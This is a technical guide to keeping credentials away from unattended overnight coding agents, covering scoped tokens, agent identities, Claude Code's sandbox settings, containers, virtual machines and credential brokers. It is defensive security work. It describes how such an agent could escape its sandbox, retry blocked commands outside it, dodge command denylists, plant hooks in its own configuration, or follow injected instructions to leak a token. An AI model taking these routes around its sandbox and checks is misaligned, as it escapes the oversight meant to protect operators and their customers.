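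Some credentials are too powerful for an unattended run even when a job seems to call for them:

- **Production write access.** A mistake can affect customers for hours before anyone notices it.
- **Publishing and deployment rights.** Other people may install a bad release overnight, and withdrawing it does not remove it from their machines.
- **Email and other password-reset channels.** These include phone messages that also appear on the computer.
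- **Browser sessions.** A session usually permits everything the user can do on a site, and few sites offer a more limited version.
- **Identity administration.** An agent that can add users or change roles can give itself any access the operator withheld.
- **The power to issue more credentials.** This covers creating tokens, reading a secret store and using refresh tokens.

The last two items matter most because they can undo the rest of the selection. The employee in NordLayer's second case, for example, used an API token to get around a restricted connection.

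Government guidance supports caution in choosing these credentials. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It recommends that a human approve high-impact actions in advance, and that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. It also recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

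One of its hypothetical cases shows why production access is hard to limit through instructions alone. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so it can install security updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A narrower credential would have blocked the log cleanup, whoever asked for it.

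The example job gains nothing from production access, and a developer who starts a job before going to bed usually has no monitoring and nobody to respond to failures overnight. A company can have both, which makes it more reasonable to give agents broader access. Anthropic reports that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier, and that they are more productive for it. Permit.io also accepts that some autonomous systems need production access to be useful.

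### When the job needs more

A database migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column or a rule about what a column may contain. The agent can write and test one with the same short list of credentials, because a local database is enough to check that the script runs and can be reversed. The migration may still cause problems in production. A rule that no two customers may share an email address will pass on synthetic data that has no duplicates and fail on a real table that has some. A change that takes a second on a thousand rows may lock a table of a hundred million rows for much longer.

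The operator can often supply the missing facts without granting access. PostgreSQL's `pg_dump --schema-only` exports the structure of a database without its rows, and the operator can run a few queries beforehand to count the rows and find the duplicates. The agent then works overnight from the schema and the query results. A person or a reviewed pipeline should still run the migration on production, with a backup ready.

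An agent that works on infrastructure usually needs a cloud credential added to the short list. Teams often describe their servers and networks in files and use a tool such as Terraform to compare those files with what is running. This comparison, called a plan, normally needs read access to the cloud account. In Help Net Security, Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing and applying a change. The agent can run the plan and propose the change, but applying it requires the same review and pipeline as a human's change.

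Even read access to infrastructure is risky. Terraform's state file, its record of existing resources, often contains passwords in plain text, and making a plan can run programs that the project's files specify. An agent that edits those files could therefore run its own commands with the planning credential. The agent could instead push its change and let a person start the plan in the morning. This keeps the cloud credential away from the agent, but the agent loses the feedback it would use to correct its work overnight. A separate test account with no real data or secrets is a better choice for teams that can maintain one.

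A package release is the clearest case where limiting the credential is not enough. Even with a token that covers only one package, the agent can send a harmful version to everyone who installs it, as the attackers did with Nx. The agent can choose the version number, write the release notes and build the package, but a person should decide whether to publish it.

An agent may still be able to publish a package after the operator removes the publishing token. npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, let a project's pipeline publish with a temporary identity instead of a stored token. If the pipeline starts whenever someone adds a version tag to the repository, an agent that can add tags can publish a release. For this job, the operator has to check what each change to the repository will trigger and require a person's approval before the publishing step.

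### Whether the agent should have its own identity

A limited credential can belong to the operator's account or to a separate account for the agent. A separate account lets the service record which actions came from the agent, whereas actions taken through the operator's account appear under the operator's name. A third option is delegated access, where the agent has its own identity and each request also identifies the person it is working for.

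Thakker, in Help Net Security, would rule out borrowing the person's login. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it runs under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only labels and routing. An agent that changes infrastructure for an engineer carries its own identity and the engineer's, and can do only what both are allowed to do. This reduces the confused deputy problem, because a person with few rights cannot use a more powerful agent to do what they are not allowed to do themselves.

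*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It warns that running an agent from a developer's local account makes it hard to prove later who did what. For the many developers who prefer to work locally, it suggests a tightly controlled container as one option. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and denying access to any agent that is not on it.

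Attribution is the strongest reason to give an agent its own account. Anyone can set the author name on a Git commit to anything, so an investigator relies mainly on the hosting service's record of which account pushed the code. If the operator and the agent share an account, that record may not show which of them pushed a bad change overnight. The same problem arises when several agents share an account.

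Giving the agent a separate account can also change how review works. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, so if the agent uses the operator's account, someone else has to give any required approval. If the agent has its own account, the operator may be able to approve its work alone. That is convenient for a small project, but a team that expects two people to look at each change should require a second reviewer for the agent's pull requests.

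Revocation is a weaker reason to give the job a separate account, because a separate token is often enough. Anthropic gives each session of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, a limited token that it can revoke without affecting the user's own. A developer can do much the same by creating one token per job under their own account and cancelling it if something goes wrong. A separate account makes it easier to revoke many credentials at once, since an administrator can cut them all off by suspending the account.

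The main drawback of an agent account is administration. Somebody has to create the account, give it access to each project, and remember to remove it. A forgotten agent account with working keys is a new risk, so the agencies recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. Delegated access requires even more setup. Goel notes that tokens that act on a user's behalf need infrastructure to manage them and can complicate work when their scopes are narrow.

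Software can take over some of this work. Agyn, as Benkovich and Valkov describe it, creates a new identity each time an agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. It also puts secrets only in the containers that need them, not in the one where the agent runs. But Agyn requires a Kubernetes cluster (a system for running containers across many machines), along with its own network and authorisation services. That may suit a company with many agents but is far too much for one developer with one overnight job.

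No finished standard settles this question yet. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began its work on it in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), a concept paper that asked for comments. The paper drew about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said that respondents disagreed on whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and that more favoured extensions.

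On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for, but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as open for comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

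Until that guide appears, the choice depends mostly on how many people and agents share the project. A developer working alone can reasonably use a separate, limited token for each job under their own account, though the logs will show their name. A team should give a recurring agent its own account so that colleagues can tell which changes it made. A new account also starts with almost no access, so the operator has to add each permission deliberately and is less likely to overlook an old one.

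## Starting the sandbox without the operator's credentials

Giving an agent a scoped set of credentials limits it only if the sandbox contains no others. Starting from an empty environment also makes mistakes easier to notice, because a missing key usually makes a command fail, whereas a key the operator forgot to remove causes no error.

For the example job, a clean start has seven steps:

1. Create an environment with no inherited variables and an empty home folder.
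2. Copy in a fresh clone of the repository, not the operator's working folder.
3. Connect no local sockets except one that leads to a controlled proxy.
4. Block every network address that the job does not need, including the cloud metadata address.
5. Run the whole agent inside, along with its tool servers and hooks.
6. Add the three limited credentials.
7. Save the agent's work and delete the environment.

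### Variables and folders

On Linux and macOS, `env -i` starts a program with no inherited environment variables, and the operator adds the ones it needs, such as `PATH` and `HOME`. A new Docker container has much the same effect, because Docker passes in only the variables the operator names and any set in the image.

Clearing the environment variables is not enough if the sandbox can still read the operator's home folder. Many developers set keys in `~/.bashrc`, and a shell that loads this file sets them again. `HOME` should therefore point to a new, empty folder, and the sandbox should not be able to read the operator's home folder.

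A mount makes a folder on the host visible inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns against mounting `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` or `~/.config`. The agent's own settings folder is also risky to mount. Claude Code's `~/.claude` can hold the operator's login and settings that start other programs, so an overnight job should have a new `~/.claude` instead of the operator's.

### The project and its history

The operator's working folder usually contains files that Git ignores, such as `.env`. A fresh clone leaves out these files and any uncommitted `.claude/settings.local.json`, which may hold old passwords. The clone does include the project's whole history, so a key that someone committed and later deleted is still there.

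`git clone --depth 1` copies only the latest commit. If the source is a folder on the same machine, the operator has to put `file://` before its path, because Git otherwise ignores the `--depth` option. With only the latest commit, the agent can't look up when a line changed or search old versions for the commit that broke a test. For a job that depends on history, replacing every key that has ever been in the repository is safer than trying to hide the old commits.

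A copy of the project can still expose credentials. If someone cloned it with a token in the web address, Git saved the token in `.git/config`, and `git remote -v` prints it. A linked worktree, which is a second working folder for the same repository, shares the original's `.git` folder, and Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to parts of that folder so that `git commit` works.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, Claude Code can upload the local repository to a hosted session when a project is not connected to GitHub. It normally leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env` or `id_rsa`, but it uploads the full history of all branches, including any credentials in it. In a linked worktree, it also uploads the uncommitted changes to those files.

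### Sockets and the cloud metadata address

A local socket lets a program inside the sandbox send requests to a program outside it. The most dangerous one to share is `/var/run/docker.sock`, which controls Docker. An agent that can use it can start a container with the operator's home folder mounted, so Anthropic treats access to it as access to the host. On Linux desktops, other sockets give access to the password store and the graphical display.

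A coding agent in a virtual machine may still be able to use the operator's SSH keys. Docker's sandbox runs each agent in a small virtual machine but, according to Docker's *Credentials*, forwards the host's SSH signing program if `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` is set. Clearing that variable before starting the sandbox should prevent this.

Programs on a rented cloud machine can request tokens for the machine's own identity from the cloud metadata address, usually `169.254.169.254`. A laptop normally has no such identity, but a server rented for overnight jobs often does. The simplest solution is to rent a machine with no permissions attached. Otherwise the sandbox has to block the address.

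By default, Claude Code only partly blocks access to the metadata address. Its proxy refuses a hostname that resolves only to that address, but this check does not cover a command that connects directly to the IP address. Whether that connection goes through depends on the list of allowed domains and the approval mode. Under Anthropic's documented rules, it would go through if the operator has turned approval off and has not made the list strict.

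### Tool servers, hooks and leftover state

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session. In Claude Code, hooks, local MCP servers and several helper programs run outside the built-in sandbox with the operator's full access. An agent that cannot read a database password may still be able to query the database through an MCP server that has the password.

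These programs can come from the operator's personal settings or from the repository. Apache Magpie, discussed below, points out that MCP servers in the personal settings join every project session, with their tokens. The empty home folder keeps those out. The repository's programs are listed in `.mcp.json` or `.claude/settings.json`, so the operator has to read those files before the run and delete any entry that the job doesn't need.

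NVIDIA recommends putting the whole development environment in the sandbox, including hooks and start-up scripts, and considers it mandatory to block the agent from writing to its own configuration files. Otherwise the agent, on its own or steered by text it reads, can add a hook overnight that runs outside the sandbox when the operator opens the project in the morning.

An earlier run can also leave credentials in the sandbox. According to Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*, signing in to an agent interactively can write credentials inside the sandbox. They remain there if the operator reuses the sandbox for the next job. Shell history, package caches and saved machine images can also retain credentials. It is therefore better to delete the sandbox after each job and create the next one from an image that never contained a secret. Deleting a key from a finished container image is not reliable,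 because an earlier layer may still contain it.

### Claude Code's local sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is convenient, but it is mainly designed for daytime work with fewer approval prompts. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox is off by default. When turned on, it covers shell commands and the programs they start. These can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but have no direct network connection.

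Sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an earlier version of the same guide, lists `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/` among the locations readable by default. Turning on the sandbox without changing anything else limits where stolen keys can be sent, but the agent can still read them.

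Five settings matter most when nobody is present:

| Setting | What happens without it | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `sandbox.enabled` | Commands run with the operator's full access | Commands run in the sandbox |
| `failIfUnavailable` | If the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it | Claude Code exits at startup |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false` | Claude can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox | Claude Code ignores the request to leave the sandbox |
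| `strictAllowlist` | The approval mode decides about hosts that are not on the list | Commands can reach only the hosts on the list |
| `deny` entries under `sandbox.credentials` | Commands can read the operator's credential files and variables | Claude Code blocks the listed files and removes the listed variables |

The second setting makes the sandbox fail closed, so the run stops if a component is missing. On Linux, the sandbox depends on two separate packages, `bubblewrap` and `socat`. Without this setting, if an operator moves the job to a new server and forgets to install one of them, the agent runs without a sandbox.

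Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox after the sandbox blocks it, which is a particular problem overnight, when nobody is watching. In manual mode, it asks before retrying. If the operator has turned off approval, the retry runs without a prompt, and in auto mode a classifier decides. An existing rule that allows a command, such as `curl`, also allows its retry outside the sandbox.

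If the operator disables retries through the `--settings` flag, recent versions of Claude Code also ignore repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. Setting this in the personal settings file instead also keeps retries off, but the repository can still list commands to run outside the sandbox.

The `deny` entries cover only what the operator lists, so a forgotten file stays readable. A better approach is to block the whole home folder and then allow the project folder again, which Claude Code supports with `denyRead` and `allowRead`. The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` has a similar effect without separate path rules.

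The other gap is that `deny` entries apply only to shell commands. Claude's file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox and follows permission rules, so it can open a file that `cat` cannot. A permission rule that denies `Read(~/.ssh/**)` covers both, because it blocks the tool and Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's own restrictions.

Some fixes for tools that fail in the sandbox expose the operator's credentials again. On macOS, `gh` may fail inside the sandbox because it cannot verify the server's certificate. One of Anthropic's suggested fixes is to add `gh *` to `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. `gh` then works, but with the operator's stored login and full access. For the overnight job, the operator should find another way to open the pull request.

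Even with every setting in place, Anthropic does not consider the built-in sandbox sufficient for fully unattended runs, because it doesn't cover the file tools, MCP servers or hooks. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, started with `srt claude`, puts the whole Claude Code process in a similar sandbox. It blocks network access and most writes by default, but the operator must deny reads of credential files. It also starts when its default settings file is missing, so a successful start doesn't prove that the operator's rules are active.

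### Adding layers around the local sandbox

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes how one open-source project strengthens Claude Code's sandbox for people who handle unpublished security reports. Such reports often come from strangers, so they are an obvious place for prompt injection. The setup has four layers:

- A wrapper script removes environment variables that look like credentials before Claude Code starts.
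- The sandbox blocks shell commands from reading the home folder.
- Permission rules stop Claude's own tools from reading credential files, and block commands such as `curl` and `aws`.
- Claude Code asks for confirmation before actions that other people can see, such as `git push`.

Apache Magpie acknowledges that the rules against particular commands are weak. An agent can avoid a rule against `curl` by writing `/usr/bin/curl` or by making the same request from a short Python script. Magpie therefore relies on the network allowlist to stop data from leaving and uses the command rules to catch careless attempts.

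The exception is `gh`, which the setup runs outside the sandbox so that it can use its login. The rules keep the agent from opening the file that holds the token, but `gh auth token` prints the token, so that command needs its own rule. The allowlist does not help either, since `gh` runs outside the sandbox and GitHub is on the list anyway. Magpie says that confirmation by a person is the control that matters for these commands.

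That makes the setup a poor fit for an overnight run unless the operator changes it. Nobody is there to answer a confirmation prompt, so the prompt either stops the job or has to be removed. If it is removed, `gh` has the operator's login with no effective check. The first three layers are still useful overnight if the operator takes `gh` off the list of excluded commands.

*A credential-isolation tool, not a general-purpose sandbox* (2026) describes a narrower approach. It is the design record of a tool that confines Claude Code inside a developer's container. The tool is meant only to keep the host's credentials away from an agent steered by a hostile prompt, file or tool result. The record rejects the broader goal of containing any program, because bubblewrap cannot do that inside such a container and because claiming otherwise would attract bug reports about threats the tool wasn't designed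 to stop.

This narrow scope makes the tool easier to check. Each defence closes one known route, and operators rarely think of some of these routes. For example, under X11, an older Linux display system, one program can watch another's keystrokes. A terminal feature called TIOCSTI lets a program insert text as if the user had typed it, so an agent could leave a command for the operator's own shell to run.

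The tool is not designed to stop attacks on the kernel or protect secrets in the project folder. It leaves internet access open, although a later decision added a block on internal network addresses. An operator who uses it overnight therefore needs to restrict internet destinations separately, or the agent can send the job's own credentials anywhere on the internet.

### A minimal container

A container is closer to the empty environment that the clean start requires. The command below follows Anthropic's hardened example, with higher resource limits and a project folder that the agent can change:

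```bash
docker run --rm --user 1000:1000 \
  --network none --read-only \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 8g --cpus 4 --pids-limit 500 \
  --tmpfs /home/agent:rw,nosuid,size=1g \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,nosuid,size=1g \
  -v /srv/jobs/shop:/workspace \
  -v /srv/jobs/proxy.sock:/run/proxy.sock \
  agent-image
```

| Option | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `--rm` | Deletes the container when it stops |
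| `--user 1000:1000` | Runs the agent as an ordinary user instead of the administrator |
| `--network none` | Cuts the container off from all other machines and containers |
| `--read-only` | Prevents changes to the container's system files |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes special Linux privileges, such as changing network settings |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Stops programs such as `sudo` from gaining extra rights |
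| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | Limit memory, processor time and the number of processes |
| `--tmpfs` | Creates an empty folder in memory that disappears when the container stops |
| First `-v` | Shares one host folder, which holds the fresh clone |
| Second `-v` | Connects the container to a proxy on the host |

Anthropic's version also loads a custom seccomp profile, which lists the requests that programs may make to the kernel. Without a custom profile, Docker uses its standard one, which blocks about 44 kinds of request.

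Most of these options make it harder to break out of the container or overload the host. The credentials stay out of the container mainly because the command passes in no environment variables and doesn't mount the home folder or the Docker and SSH sockets.

The agent still has to reach its model, so all outside traffic goes through the proxy. Claude Code expects an ordinary network address, so a small relay inside the container has to pass traffic from a local port to the proxy's socket. Anthropic mounts the socket as read-only, but this does not limit what the agent can send through it, so the restrictions have to be in the proxy's rules.

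The sandbox's restrictions can break the job. With `--network none`, the local test database has to run in the same container. Some tools install programs in the home folder, which is held in memory, and Docker doesn't let programs run from there unless the operator adds `exec`. Anthropic's original limits of 2 GB of memory and 100 processes may be too low for a large test suite.

### Virtual machines and hosted sessions

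A virtual machine's separate kernel matters most when the agent runs unreviewed code, but the agent could still escape. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent chained several vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. If the host is the operator's laptop, an escaped agent may find all the credentials that the sandbox was meant to exclude. Running the sandbox on a separate machine with no personal logins avoids this.

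A new virtual machine contains none of the operator's files, variables or logins, but products for developers often add some of them back for convenience. Prasakis's macOS sandbox, SideKernel, automatically shares the folder from which the operator starts it. Docker's sandbox does the same, so starting either one from the home folder would share everything in it. SideKernel also copies in the operator's Claude Code plugins and can save the machine's state for later sessions. It keeps the Claude login on the host, where a proxy adds it to requests.

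In Anthropic's hosted service, as the company described it in November 2026, each session gets a new virtual machine with a fresh clone of the repository. The operator's GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists what does not carry over from the operator's machine, including personal settings, personal MCP servers and browser-based logins such as Amazon's single sign-on.

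Credentials can still enter the sandbox if the operator adds them to the service. Any command in the session can read the variables in the environment's settings. A newer feature, network secrets, lets the agent use a key without seeing it, but the key works in every session that uses the same environment until somebody deletes it. Running the overnight job in a separate environment prevents it from accessing keys meant for other work.

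Connectors and saved setup files are two other routes that are easy to miss. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as a bug tracker, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, so they keep working even if the operator turns off the session's network access. The service also saves the files a setup script creates and reuses them for about seven days, so a token the script writes to disk will reappear in later sessions.

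A session can use any repository that the connected GitHub account can access, even if the operator installed Claude's GitHub app on only a few. Anthropic's proxy restricts GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to that session, so the operator should attach only the one that the job needs.

| Environment | Credentials absent by construction | Credentials that depend on configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
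| Claude Code's local sandbox | None | All files, variables, sockets and tool servers on the operator's machine |
| Minimal container | The host's variables, home folder, keychain, browser sessions and sockets | Anything in a mount, a passed variable, the image or the project; a rented machine's identity if the network is on |
| Virtual machine | The same as for a container | Shared folders, forwarded SSH signing, saved machine state, a rented machine's identity |
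| Hosted session | Everything that exists only on the operator's machine, and the GitHub token itself | Committed secrets, variables, network secrets, connectors and attached repositories |

The hosted session takes the least work for a developer with one overnight job, if the code is on GitHub and the company allows it on Anthropic's servers. The container is better when the code has to stay local, and a virtual machine is worth the extra effort when the agent will install many unfamiliar packages. The built-in sandbox is a useful second layer inside any of them.

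### How many developers use a sandbox

Many developers who use coding agents apparently do not isolate them. Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using an isolation environment, 7 (10.3%) had stopped using one, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

The sample is small and not representative. Prasakis recruited through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and student forums at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. These people probably use sandboxes more than most, so Prasakis expects the true rate to be well below 38.2%. However, 7 of the 35 people who had never used an isolation environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Some of them may have had partial protection, although Claude Code users would have had to turn its sandbox on first.

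Lack of awareness seems to be a bigger obstacle than difficulty. Of the 35 respondents who gave reasons for not using a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, while only 4 had looked into one and found it too hard (they could choose several reasons). Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were network problems and having to set up tools and logins from scratch, with 8 mentions each.

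The complaint about logins arises because the sandbox starts without the operator's credentials. Products that avoid this by sharing the operator's existing logins may give the agent the access that the sandbox was supposed to withhold. A reusable image with the tools but no logins solves most of the problem without that risk. The operator sets up the image once, and each new job needs only its own short list of credentials.

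## Letting the agent use a credential it cannot read

The example job still needs three limited credentials: a model key, a token for one GitHub repository, and a read-only token for the company's package registry. None of them has to enter the sandbox, because a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox, can hold them and add them to approved requests. The agent sees at most a worthless placeholder.

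The coding agent can still use a credential it cannot copy, as with `ssh-agent`. BoxLite, whose software runs code in sandboxes, warns that its placeholder is not an authorisation boundary. The operator therefore needs tokens with narrow permissions as well as a broker.

### One request from start to finish

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox of the same name, whose demonstration run illustrates the mechanism. The operator gave the sandbox a GitHub token named `GH` and tied it to one host, `api.github.com`, and one header line, `Authorization`, where services usually look for a key. Inside the sandbox, the variable `GH` held only a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits. The operator then ran `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to ask GitHub which account the token belonged to.

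Such a request goes through six steps:

1. `curl` puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header and asks the broker for a connection to `api.github.com`.
2. The broker checks whether the sandbox may contact that host.
3. The broker decrypts the request and finds the placeholder.
4. The broker checks that this token may go to this host in this header.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.
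6. The broker removes any copy of the token from GitHub's reply and passes the reply to `curl`.

| Moment | Visible in the sandbox | Visible to the broker | Visible to GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `curl` asks for a connection | The request, with the placeholder | Only the host's name and port | Nothing |
| The broker decrypts the request | The request, with the placeholder | The request, with the placeholder | Nothing |
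| The broker forwards the request | The request, with the placeholder | The request, with the real token | The request, with the real token |
| GitHub replies | Nothing yet | The reply, with any copy of the token | Its own reply |
| The broker returns the reply | The reply, without the token | Both versions of the reply | Nothing more |

In the demonstration, GitHub returned the account's name, so it had received the real token.

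Step 4 matters most because without it, an agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server and the broker would fill in the real token on the way. The operator therefore needs one list of hosts that the sandbox may contact and another of hosts that may receive each key. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, `allowed_domains` lists the hosts the sandbox may contact, and each credential has its own `allowed_hosts`. With both lists, the example job can download packages from a registry that never receives the GitHub token.

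The broker removes the token from the reply because some services repeat parts of a request in error messages or debugging pages. Tracekit Box looks for the token as plain text and in four encoded forms, and asks the service for uncompressed replies so that it can search them. Other brokers skip this step. NVIDIA says in its documentation that the proxy in OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, does not modify response content.

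### Why the sandbox has to trust the broker's certificate

Web traffic normally travels over TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. If `curl` encrypts a request to GitHub, an ordinary proxy between them can forward the request but cannot read or change it, so the proxy cannot replace the placeholder.

TLS also protects against impostors. A server proves its name with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, and each computer has a list of authorities it trusts. To read the request, the broker creates its own authority and uses it to sign a certificate for `api.github.com`. Only programs in the sandbox accept this certificate, because the operator or the sandbox software has added the broker's authority to the sandbox's list. The broker then opens its own connection to the real GitHub.

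Anyone with the authority's private key could impersonate websites to every program that trusts it. The key should therefore stay outside the sandbox, and the operator should not make their own computer trust the authority. Cloudflare (2026) creates a new authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key in a separate process. According to microsandbox's *TLS interception*, the tool keeps one authority per machine by default and reuses it for later sandboxes, so a stolen key would affect all of them. Tracekit Box creates one per sandbox and restricts it to the hosts meant to receive a secret.

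The broker must also check the real server's certificate before it sends anything. If it accepted any certificate, a server posing as GitHub would receive the real token.

Certificates often cause trouble during set-up because many programs keep their own list of trusted authorities. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists six environment variables that OpenShell sets for this reason, including one for Node.js and one for Git. A program will fail to connect if none of these variables covers it, or if it accepts only one particular certificate for a service, a practice known as pinning.

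### Comparing the designs

The operator can avoid the certificate problem for model requests by setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to a local address such as `http://localhost:8080`. Claude Code then sends those requests there without encryption, and the broker adds the key and forwards them to Anthropic over an encrypted connection. In the minimal container, the relay passes this traffic to the broker's socket. The setting covers only model requests, so the operator needs another design for the GitHub and registry tokens.

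In header replacement, the broker writes the key into the header of every request to a listed host, overwriting whatever the agent put there. Docker Sandboxes works this way for most services. Docker's *Manage credentials* gives `proxy-managed` as an example of what the agent sees instead of the key. An injected instruction might tell the agent to upload files to the attacker's account on an approved service, using the attacker's own key. If the broker overwrites that key with the operator's, the files at least go to the operator's account.

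In placeholder replacement, the broker changes only requests that contain the placeholder. This method suits programs that check a key's format when they start, because the operator can often choose a placeholder in that format. The risk depends on where the broker replaces the placeholder. Tracekit Box replaces it in one header and blocks it everywhere else that the broker can read. Docker's experimental custom secrets replace it anywhere in a request to an approved host, including the body.

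A broker that replaces placeholders in request bodies can publish the key. Suppose an operator stores a GitHub token as a custom secret, and an injected instruction tells the agent to post the value of `GH_TOKEN` as a public comment. GitHub is an approved host, so under Docker's documented rule the broker would replace the placeholder in the comment with the real token. Docker recommends using its ordinary service secrets wherever they fit.

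A tool outside the sandbox can perform the whole action instead. For example, the agent gives the tool a title and a branch name, and the tool opens the pull request with its own credential. This doesn't require intercepting encrypted traffic, and the tool can offer fewer actions than the credential permits. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent connected to GitHub's tool server can use only two tools, `search_issues` and `issue_read`. A tool that accepts any database query or any web address loses most of this benefit, because the agent can use it to do almost anything the credential allows.

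The operator can also run the agent's control loop, the main part of the harness, outside the sandbox. The harness holds the model key and sends only commands and file operations into the sandbox, so no code inside needs to call the model. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes a setup where the developer's own application runs the harness. OpenAI also offers to run the harness for developers.

When OpenAI runs the harness and the developer supplies the machine, the machine still needs a key to identify itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read this key, but the key can only be used to connect environments. The application's key, which can be used to start sessions and pay for model use, stays outside the machine.

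Running the agent loop outside the sandbox is safe only if all of the harness's tools act inside it. Claude Code's file tools run outside its built-in sandbox, so that sandbox does not meet this condition.

| Design | Suited to | Broker's certificate needed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local address | Model requests | No | Covers nothing else |
| Header replacement | Web services that expect a key in a header | Yes | Cannot handle keys elsewhere in the request |
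| Placeholder replacement | Programs that check the key's format, and keys in unusual places | Yes | Can put the real key in the wrong place if the rule is too broad |
| Tool outside the sandbox | Databases, signing and single, well-defined actions | No | Somebody has to write and secure the tool |
| Control loop outside the sandbox | The model key | No | Other keys still need one of the designs above |

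In the example job, a local address is the simplest choice for the model key. Header replacement suits the GitHub and registry tokens because both services accept a token in a header.

### Brokers on the operator's machine

Docker Sandboxes normally stores real credentials in the operating system's keychain. If there is no keychain, as is often the case on a Linux server, Docker saves them in a file protected only by file permissions. The agent can't read the file from its virtual machine, but any program running under the operator's account can. Docker also makes a stored secret available to all sandboxes unless the operator names one with `--sandbox`.

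The broker can fetch a credential from another program when it needs one. Docker's example for GitHub is `sbx secret set github --command 'gh auth token'`, which is convenient but supplies the operator's ordinary login. The agent cannot read that token but can use it on every private repository the login covers. Storing a token limited to one repository avoids this. Docker sends the GitHub credential to six hosts, including the one for gists, which are snippets that users can share publicly.

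Claude Code's masking mode does a similar job for shell commands in its built-in sandbox. Commands get a placeholder that changes with each session, and the sandbox's proxy inserts the real value into their requests. According to Anthropic, the operator must turn on an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, so that the proxy can decrypt those requests. Claude Code accepts masking rules only from the operator's or an administrator's settings. Otherwise, a hostile repository could include a rule that sends the operator's key to an attacker's server.

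Masking also works on files, but its effect depends on the operating system. On Linux, a command that opens a masked file gets a copy with the placeholder in it. The operator can supply a pattern that marks which part of the file is secret, so that `gh`, for example, can still read the rest of its settings. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file entirely, so a tool that logs in with that file stops working.

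Three details can undo the protection:

- **A pattern that matches nothing.** By default, Claude Code skips the rule and commands can read the real file. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` blocks the file instead, which is the better choice for an overnight run.
- **A missing `injectHosts` list.** The proxy then inserts the real value in requests to every host on the allowlist. A GitHub token could end up in the logs of an unrelated service.
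- **Claude's own file tools.** As with `deny` entries, masking does not cover them, so the file also needs a permission rule.

Anthropic suggests checking that a file is masked by asking Claude to print it in a sandboxed command. If the mask has failed, this test sends the real token to the model, so the operator should first run it with a revoked token.

### Brokers in hosted sandboxes

In Anthropic's hosted sessions, network secrets use header replacement. The company's proxy adds the key after a request has left the virtual machine, so the sandbox needs no placeholder. Anthropic does not let anyone view the key once it is saved.

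A network secret also lets the agent connect to the secret's hosts, even if the environment's network settings would otherwise block them. An operator who adds a key for a reporting service therefore also gives the agent another place to send data.

Anthropic's proxy does not add network secrets to requests for the main public package registries, such as `registry.npmjs.org` and `pypi.org`. In the example job, the operator therefore cannot supply the token this way if the company keeps its private packages on npm's public registry. An ordinary environment variable would work, but any command in the session could read it. A registry at the company's own address can receive a network secret if it accepts connections from the internet. GitHub requests do not get network secrets either, because a separate proxy handles them.

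Set-up scripts do not get network secrets, because they run before Claude Code connects to the proxy. If two secrets have overlapping but different host patterns, the proxy sends only one of them, and the settings page shows no warning.

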